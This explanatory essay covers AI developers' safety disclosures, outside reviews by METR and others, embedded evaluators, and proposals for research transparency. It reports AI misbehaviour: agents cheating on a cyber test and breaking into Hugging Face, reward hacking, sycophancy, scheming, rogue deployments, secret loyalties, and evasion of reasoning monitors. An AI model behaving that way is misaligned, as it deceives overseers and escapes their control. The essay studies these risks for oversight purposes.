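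According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and details of jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards). STREAM takes a similar approach. It includes an example question about modifying a pathogen in which the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps are blacked out. A reader can still see that answering the question requires a detailed protocol rather than a textbook fact. The developer also states how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

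The table suggests what a developer can publish in place of the dangerous details.

| What to withhold | What to publish instead |
|---|---|
| The questions and answers | The number and format of the questions, and one redacted example |
| The steps of a successful attack or protocol | Which broad stages the model completed, and how graders decided that it had succeeded |
| The jailbreaks the testers used | Whether they got past the safeguards, how long they spent trying, and how often the model still refused |
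| Prompts that draw out dangerous abilities | The tools, attempts and token limits, and an outside expert's view on whether the elicitation was good enough |

Without the second column, readers may be unable to interpret the result. In its Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps needed to make them. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how detailed the answers had to be. Anthropic could have made much of this clear by publishing a single redacted question, without revealing the test to attackers.

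McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms the relevant point in the report. The confirmation has to be specific. "An expert reviewed our elicitation" is much less useful than "an expert with access to all our prompts judged that they followed best practice".

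SecureBio has two further rules that developers could adopt. It states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it doesn't let AI developers remove unfavourable results. Without the second rule, a company could use "security" as an excuse to hide a high score.

Sometimes the exact score is sensitive because it could draw attackers to the most capable model. A developer could then publish a broad range and a clear verdict, and give the exact score to the outside reviewer. It should still report the number of attempts, the human baseline and the threshold, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

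## Having outsiders check the disclosure

Larkfield has given the Tern Institute unpublished material, including its grader records and the instructions for its filter. How much Tern's approval should reassure readers depends on what it could check with this access. The table compares four kinds of access, which reviewers often combine.

| What Tern has | What it can check | What it still has to take on trust |
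|---|---|---|
| The public documents | Whether Larkfield's conclusions follow from its evidence, and whether its statements contradict each other | Every fact and score |
| Confidential answers to questions | Whether the detailed answers fit the public claims and each other | Whether the answers are true, and anything Tern didn't think to ask about |
| The model and its raw reasoning | Test scores, how readable the reasoning is, how often the model cheats | How Larkfield trained the model, and whether it has a more capable one |
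| A desk inside the company, with access to records and staff | What graders received, which tests Larkfield dropped, whether staff agree with the official account | Anything Larkfield didn't record or kept outside the agreed scope |

### Reviewing a published argument

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders can do with little more than a public document. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining an argument that Google DeepMind had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company clarified one point before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

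The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (understanding what it is and its situation) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where serious harm occurred without anyone trying to evade detection. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and led to losses of over $460 million. If a careless change can get past ordinary oversight, a deliberately harmful one might too.

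How much these examples prove depends on what counts as severe harm. Google DeepMind did not define the term in the safety case, so the reviewers could show that the argument had a gap but not how large it was. They adopted their own definition, with losses above $1 billion as one threshold, and Knight Capital lost less than that. In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity", and arguably neither incident was that bad.

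They also found that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers needed the company to answer other questions. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues think these gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise Google DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

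### Asking follow-up questions

METR had much more information when it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments. For the 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and written answers to a checklist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not the answers. One item was a request for Anthropic to confirm that the model had never received a negative reward for reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking. That request is far more specific than the published assurance about GPT-5.

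Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This exchange is the best evidence so far that confidential questions can improve a disclosure about training on reasoning. METR had no training records to check the first answer against, so the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate again and report what it found.

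METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could compare their accounts. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very weak evidence, and a company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so.

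METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions before completing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its two major objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved well because it recognised tests, and that the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without supervision.

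Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its tests, in which the model tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

#### A survey of 16 employees

METR was most critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey.

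The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance" within three months. Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five but not the others, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

Even 15 clear answers would have established very little. The survey would have produced the same result if all 15 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

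METR relied on public experience with the model in its sabotage review too. Reviewers have no such evidence for a model that only the company's staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so they will need either better experiments or direct access from the company.

Companies often revise a report in response to a review, which can hide how weak the first version was. In the pilot, METR's list of issues shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant as both documents changed, but the public saw only the final versions. For each of its two 2026 reviews, METR published one version covering Anthropic's original document and another covering the planned revision, and recommended that people read the first.

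### Should the company argue that its model is safe?

Google DeepMind called its document a safety case, while Anthropic calls its documents risk reports. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this choice affects what employees look for. An employee writing a safety case has to argue that the model is safe. Greenblatt thinks a company would very likely go ahead even if it couldn't make a good case, so managers would want the document to make the company look as good as possible. An employee compiling a risk report has to collect the strongest evidence on both sides, though managers may still press for a mild version.

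The risk report Greenblatt proposes would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not need to state an overall level of risk. People disagree a lot about the danger from advanced AI, so he thinks the evidence is more useful than the company's verdict.

The main objection is that this is too lenient on companies. A developer decides which evidence to look for and can hide what it finds. If critics have to produce compelling evidence of danger, a company benefits from never having looked for any, whereas that lack of evidence would count against the company if it had to prove safety.

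Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones, and he doubts that a badly argued safety case would be enough to trigger strong action. He suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, and should say when they can no longer make a convincing one.

METR's reviews suggest that what the document is called matters less than Greenblatt hopes. Anthropic introduced its pilot risk report as an argument that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, so its staff were doing much the same job as people writing a safety case. The February report also shows what the burden of proof would change in practice, because Anthropic had not established that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR filled the gap with its own evidence. A reviewer should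 therefore judge separately, as METR did, whether the conclusion is probably true and whether the company has shown it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. It covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their models and raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about the models' capabilities, how fast the models were improving, and how the companies used and monitored AI.

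METR could check some of the companies' answers against its own evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, such as trying to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also used incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It depended on the companies for facts about training, such as their statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. That statement can be true even if a fault like the one Anthropic disclosed in April has exposed the reasoning to graders.

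METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to find and stop.

#### The price of cooperation

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But METR needed their approval to use non-public facts, and until they gave it, they could withdraw without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

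METR's redaction statement also gives readers only limited assurance. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers learn from the statement that METR thinks the missing facts don't change its conclusions, but they can't judge this for themselves.

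METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the silent exit option and how readily it objected to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader of METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary arrangement, though publishing these compromises makes METR's report easier to interpret.

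Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report at METR, writes in *Planned Obsolescence* that secrecy was a problem, in addition to the need to justify each question in advance and the lawyers' review of the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could see all the information and discuss it. When they could finally talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up, but by then they could no longer question the companies as freely. Cotra would prefer much wider access to the companies' research, but expects the world will probably have to accept a more limited system of outside audits.

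### When a company removes text

Some secrets are legitimate, so a reviewer has to tell the public whether a redaction matters without disclosing what it covers. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four questions:

- How much did the company remove, and of what kind?
- Are its stated reasons correct?
- Does its interest in secrecy reasonably outweigh the public's interest in the information?
- Does the removed text affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

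In the pilot, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance, but two mattered to its assessment. They concerned how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had shared an estimate with METR, along with some details about the two models.

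Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. It found that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. These judgements are useful because readers can see how METR applied the rules to each passage.

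Redwood Research proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the company would first publish a redaction policy limited mostly to dangerous information and to key intellectual property with little relevance to risk. Outside reviewers would then state whether each redaction follows the policy, whether it removes important evidence of risk and whether it is reasonable. They need to answer all three because a redaction can follow a badly written policy and still hide the report's most alarming fact.

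No rule about redactions covers information that a company never put in the report. Anthropic's admission that its side-task test was flawed reached METR in private correspondence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information. A reviewer could deal with this by listing the subjects of important private answers. Tern's statement on Larkfield, also invented, might read:

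> Larkfield removed three passages from our review. Two give the size of its training run and the formula for its length penalty, and they don't affect our conclusions. The third contains our main evidence that Corvid-2 often leaves its plans out of its reasoning on short tasks. We think Larkfield should have published it. Larkfield also told us about a fault in one of its cyber tests that it doesn't mention in its report. The fault lowers our confidence in the published score.

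Larkfield could still prevent this statement from appearing if it had a veto over the whole review. According to METR, Anthropic had such a veto over METR's review of the section on automated research. Anthropic didn't use it, removed nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used the veto, readers could have known that METR had reviewed the report, but not what it found. An agreement also has to work when the company dislikes the result. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

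### Who pays the reviewer

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This support is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, though an evaluator that loses access can't do its work.

Anthropic also uses a reviewer with much closer commercial ties. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the managers of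 the joint business have a reason to want a favorable report.

Evaluators that refuse company money need another way to pay their staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

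Greenblatt suggests that reviewers might sign a contract not to take payment from any AI company for five years. He would also like several groups with different views to see the mostly unredacted report, so that the company doesn't choose a single reviewer to critique it. He doesn't think outsiders are always much better than a company's own safety staff, but the outsiders' names are public, and it is easier to criticise a company for refusing a particular reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team.

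An outside review also has to happen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not, and thought it should at least request one next time.

### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this case to argue that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and outsiders can investigate those procedures only if they can see how the company works.

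On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies then signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give further terms.

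| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | How the company builds and deploys its models | Anthropic pays |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with a limited scope |
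| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

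Anthropic's arrangement appears closer to the September pledge, but the team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says the team has six people and argues that they can't audit a frontier developer. They could still check many specific claims, for instance by reading a sample of what graders received, even though they can't read everything. Their report should therefore state which claims they checked and which parts of the company they did not examine.

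#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's programme is narrower because Apollo can investigate only agreed claims, models and periods, but its access is valuable within those limits. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Apollo will see results from reinforcement learning with the available reasoning traces and rewards. It could look for attempts that did the same work but received a lower reward because of what the model wrote in its reasoning, which no outsider could do with a system card.

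Apollo's access to employees is much more restricted. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

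*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the findings.

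Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a safety grader received the model's reasoning. If Apollo can examine the grader's records, it can check the claim and publish the result. If the records are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this weakened the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes the agreed scope very important, because OpenAI can keep a true claim from being published if the relevant records are outside it.

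Employees may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to CNBC, and said it was committed to embedding external assessors. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator who depends on candid conversations will learn less if employees think those conversations could get them fired.

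Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of evaluators, but thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The published terms support his reading, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. It is too early to judge the arrangement by its findings, since Apollo's four months, for example, won't end before March 2027.

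## Deciding how much to make public

Larkfield now has a training statement, an incident report, a list of twelve tests with their results, and the Tern Institute's review. It could publish a single page with its main answers and Tern's verdict, or all the documents with a few redactions. The most open option would be to publish its research as it happens, including its code, experiments and reasoning traces, and withhold little except the model's weights.

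A company can decide separately how open to be about each kind of information. For example, it can publish every test result and none of its code. The arguments for and against openness apply very differently to test results and code.

### What advocates expect from openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of the case for openness in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He directs the project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify a race that the least careful company might win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe the race was happening anyway. He had also oversimplified openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping everything secret, and had not taken the concentration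 of power seriously enough.

**Outsiders can catch errors.** Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects this gap to grow, and fears that only a few dozen people would then be judging whether the most advanced models are trustworthy. He thinks disclosure could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Transformer gives a small example from 2025, when OpenAI's tests missed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with users. Outside experts might have noticed, but only if they had seen the model or the test results before the update went out. Publishing a document doesn't ensure that anyone will review it carefully, because that takes a lot of work. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming took six outsiders nearly 80 working days in total.

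**If results are public, governments need not rely on company staff.** If companies keep their latest results secret, most of the experts who understand those results work for the companies that officials want to regulate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a plan for slowing AI development, considers letting rival companies review each other's work. A competitor has a good reason to report a reckless practice, but all the companies may be biased against rules for the whole industry. *AI 2040* therefore favours publication, which would let academics, courts and anyone else write their own analysis. This argument is strongest for countries without their own technical institute. The UK has one, AISI, but it depends on companies for access.

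**Rivals can see that nobody is abandoning readable reasoning.** Many researchers would regret losing models that reason in text, but each company has a reason to study alternatives in case a competitor develops one first. Suppose switching to a model with unreadable reasoning would give a company an advantage worth 10 over a year, but being unable to monitor the model would be a loss of 3. If the company can keep the method secret for the year, it gains 7 overall. If its rivals can see the method and copy it within a month, the advantage is worth less than 1, and the company is worse off for switching.

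This works only for advantages over competitors. If unreadable reasoning also made models much cheaper to run, all the companies might openly switch together. But openness would at least remove the fear of falling behind a secret project. Companies could adopt a weaker version now. Four have already told METR that their models don't use such architectures, and they could publish a dated answer with every new model.

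Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a few company executives or government officials could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Someone could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while favouring one person or group. Public training records would make such a loyalty much harder to hide. Most of what companies disclose today would not, because a company can describe its graders and tests truthfully even if it has put the loyalty into its fine-tuning data.

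### What publication costs

Publishing more could expose trade secrets. A frontier developer's lead depends heavily on algorithmic insights, which are methods for getting more capability from the same computing power. The best reply is that outsiders can learn most of what they need to know about risk without these methods. This is a convincing argument for publishing test results, incidents and answers about graders, but not for total openness, which, as Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence, would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. A company that became totally open alone would lose its advantage and get nothing comparable from its competitors.

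**Help to foreign projects.** RAND, an American research organisation, warns that theft or leaks of algorithmic improvements could save an adversary years of work, because these improvements are equivalent to roughly a threefold gain in computing power every year. Some insights might also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

Kokotajlo replies that the Chinese government will find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes frontier AI research in the US as vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and in AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, valuable algorithmic secrets leak to spies.

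The reply works well for broad facts, such as how capable an unreleased model is, and for safety arguments, which don't help anyone build a better model. But it works badly for detailed methods, because spies get only some of the secrets, often late, while publication gives all of them to everyone at once, including countries with no spies in American companies. RAND considers algorithmic insights hard to protect, since they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, but doesn't think the problem is intractable.

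**Incentives not to look for bad news.** If a company has to publish every result, its managers may prefer not to test for misbehaviour. The AI Futures Project accepts that its proposal has this problem. A reader of Transformer's article also asked whether compulsory disclosure might drive models "underground", for instance into internal use that the rules don't cover. The best reply is to let outsiders run the tests. This would be convincing if they had the same access as employees. It is only partly convincing today, because outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on an internal model or on training records.

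**Lawsuits and bad press.** A frank account of an accident can become evidence in court, and journalists may quote the worst sentence in a 200-page document. A company may also fear that a better-informed government will regulate it, or merge it with its competitors in a national programme. Two replies are that secrecy also damages a company's reputation, and that confidential reports to a government body take little staff time and attract less publicity. Neither reply fully answers the concern of a company that discloses more than its rivals, because some of the harm comes from being the only one to disclose. The public, however, benefits from a disclosure that leads to justified regulation.

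A long and candid document can make a company look as if it has the risks under control, and readers may not notice that the evidence is weak. Politicians may also treat disclosure as a substitute for action. OpenAI published the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Kokotajlo similarly told Lawfare in August 2026 that the modest transparency law in his group's scenario matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because the companies are still racing.

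The usual reply is that a developer can state the limits of its evidence prominently. Specialists will read those limits, but many people will see only a headline. There is no convincing reply to this objection. The most a company can do is state the main weakness in its evidence in the same short summary as its conclusion.

### Does openness speed up competitors?

In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo proposed a middle course between secrecy and publishing everything. Once a company's models reached certain scores, it would keep a public table of its best internal results. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring. It would also publish its safety case and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval.

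One reader expected these measures to speed up other companies a lot, because competitors would learn which lines of research work, raise money more easily, and be able to train their own models on the outputs. The reader thought that American companies spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so the argument that rivals already know everything might not apply.

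A second reader replied that these were good reasons for a company not to act alone, but that the safety question is what would happen if every company had to disclose. The answer depends on whether companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. The reader also suspected that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on. The public and officials can dismiss the same information as hype until a credible source confirms it, so disclosure might inform them more than it informs competitors.

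Suppose a developer called Larkfield is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and would use a third of any lead for extra safety work. A disclosure that helped the rival catch up by two months would cut this work from 3 months to about 2.3. If the disclosure led outside researchers to a serious flaw, finding it would probably be worth more than the lost three weeks. If Larkfield would have released its next model as soon as possible anyway, the disclosure wouldn't reduce its safety work at all.

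The first reader was sympathetic to this but raised further doubts. More sharing could speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making investment in secret methods less profitable. Careful companies may be better at keeping secrets, so a demand for openness could mean that reckless rivals gain the most at their expense. The reader put the chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to safety spending at 2% to 20%, and didn't consider any of these doubts very strong.

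Nobody in the exchange measured the speed-up, so their disagreement about it rests on informed guesses. The worry about reckless rivals has no good answer as long as disclosure is voluntary and the careful companies disclose most. But it applies mainly to sharing methods and access to models, since a reckless competitor can't do much with the news that Larkfield dropped two cyber tests.

### Total research transparency

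The most ambitious proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a plan published on 9 July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. Without this deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

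Under a proposal called total research transparency, nearly all frontier AI research would be public almost immediately. Companies would still own their data centres, but would train models and run experiments only in special research centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. Other centres would run approved models for customers. Ordinary users could keep their conversations private.

Each research centre would sort its information into three stores:

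| Store | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Model weights, the models' internal signals, some training data and some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Internal | All other information, including code, prompts and chains of thought | People inside the centre; outsiders can request any item |
| Public | Everything that has gone into or out of the centre | Everyone |

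The centre would limit outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second to make the weights harder to steal. Outsiders would bid for a share of this capacity, and everyone would get a free copy of all the data that left. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the centre, test unfinished versions of a model and run the same experiments as the company's researchers.

The limit on outgoing data is weaker than it sounds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send out at that speed in less than 12 days. The authors describe the limit as only one layer of defence. It helps mainly because a thief would have to disguise the weights in a record that anyone can inspect.

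The paper also claims that its proposal "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties. This seems too strong, because a secret loyalty could be hidden in the sealed training data. Outsiders could test the model for suspicious behaviour and read the code that selected the data, but they couldn't read all the data.

The proposal would make chains of thought public too. Korbak and colleagues fear this could tempt companies to train the chains of thought to look harmless, but outsiders would see such training in the code. Competitors could also copy the chains of thought, which the proposal accepts.

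The paper compares its proposal with three alternatives. Under *filtered transparency*, researchers would work inside a secure site with the auditors, and the public would see only redacted reports. But the researchers would take ideas with them when they went home. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors couldn't leave or send out information, so the outside world would have to trust the auditors. The last alternative is to ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, which would leave few new secrets to leak.

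### Does the conclusion follow from the leak estimates?

The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts. They still prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

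The estimates cover only the downsides of openness, so they can't establish this conclusion by themselves. Two other guesses help show what else it requires. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan says its authors see around a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

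If the chance of a successful secret project is proportional to the share of progress that leaks, it would be 7% under filtered transparency and 2% under algorithmic security. Total transparency would therefore add 3 percentage points of risk compared with the former and 8 compared with the latter. If better public debate also made the deal 10 points less likely to fail, total transparency would be better than filtered transparency unless a successful secret project were more than about three times as bad as a failed deal. Against algorithmic security, that threshold would be only 1.25 times. The paper's conclusion is therefore fairly robust against filtered transparency but not against algorithmic security, which the paper rejects partly because it considers such strict security extremely difficult.

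Openness might also make the deal more likely to fail. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes. In the plan's example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and companies and nonprofits all over the world quickly notice. Governments then have to agree on whether to ban a method everyone can already see. If they fail and the deal collapses, many companies could start racing from the same point, rather than with one or two ahead as before. The authors see an advantage in this, since no single company or country would dominate, but it would make the race harder to stop.

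#### How fast methods improve

The estimates also leave out how much progress there is to leak. Suppose a 50% leak gives a secret project half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, so that a hundredfold improvement gives it a tenfold one. The table compares a secret project's gain after four years if methods improve threefold a year, which is RAND's estimate of the current rate, with its gain if they improve by only 20% a year.

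| Proposal | Share leaked | Gain if methods improve threefold a year | Gain if methods improve by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |

According to the same comment under Mowshowitz's post, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. A 19-fold gain would make up for most of this gap, while a 1.6-fold gain would hardly matter. The conclusion therefore depends more on slowing the development of new methods than on the difference between 67% and 47%. To allow for this, the authors want most progress to come from more computing power, which can't leak.

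That creates another danger, which the AI safety researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, companies could quickly turn the extra computing power to the research the deal had restricted. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) acknowledges his criticism and notes that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

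Total research transparency would be reasonable if governments had already slowed the development of new methods and could inspect each other's data centres. That doesn't mean a single company should publish its methods now, when methods are improving quickly and governments have no such agreement.

### Ranking the disclosures

Without a deal like this, a company has to decide item by item what to publish. The ranking below is based on judgement, not measurement. Disclosures rank higher if they reveal more about risk, have smaller drawbacks for the company and the public, and can be checked by outsiders. The ranking assumes that the company leaves out hazardous test details.

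| Rank | Disclosure | What it reveals about risk | Cost of publishing it | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether any grader received the reasoning, and in roughly what share of training | A lot: whether clean traces are good evidence | Very low | Well, by sampling what graders received |
| 2 | The full list of tests, including dropped ones, with results | A lot: whether the company chose the flattering results | Low | Well, if a reviewer has a dated copy of the list |
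| 3 | Monitorability results on the same tests for every model | A lot: whether traces still reveal misbehaviour | Low, apart from bad press | Well, with access to raw traces |
| 4 | Whether the model reasons in text or in internal signals | A lot: whether anyone can read the reasoning | Low, unless the answer reveals a new method | Well, with access to the architecture |
| 5 | Accidents and failed safeguards | A lot: how the company's precautions work in practice | Moderate: lawsuits and bad press | Partly, since the company may not have looked |
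| 6 | The existence and test results of internal models | A lot: early warning of new capabilities | Moderate: may spur competitors on | Partly, and only from inside the company |
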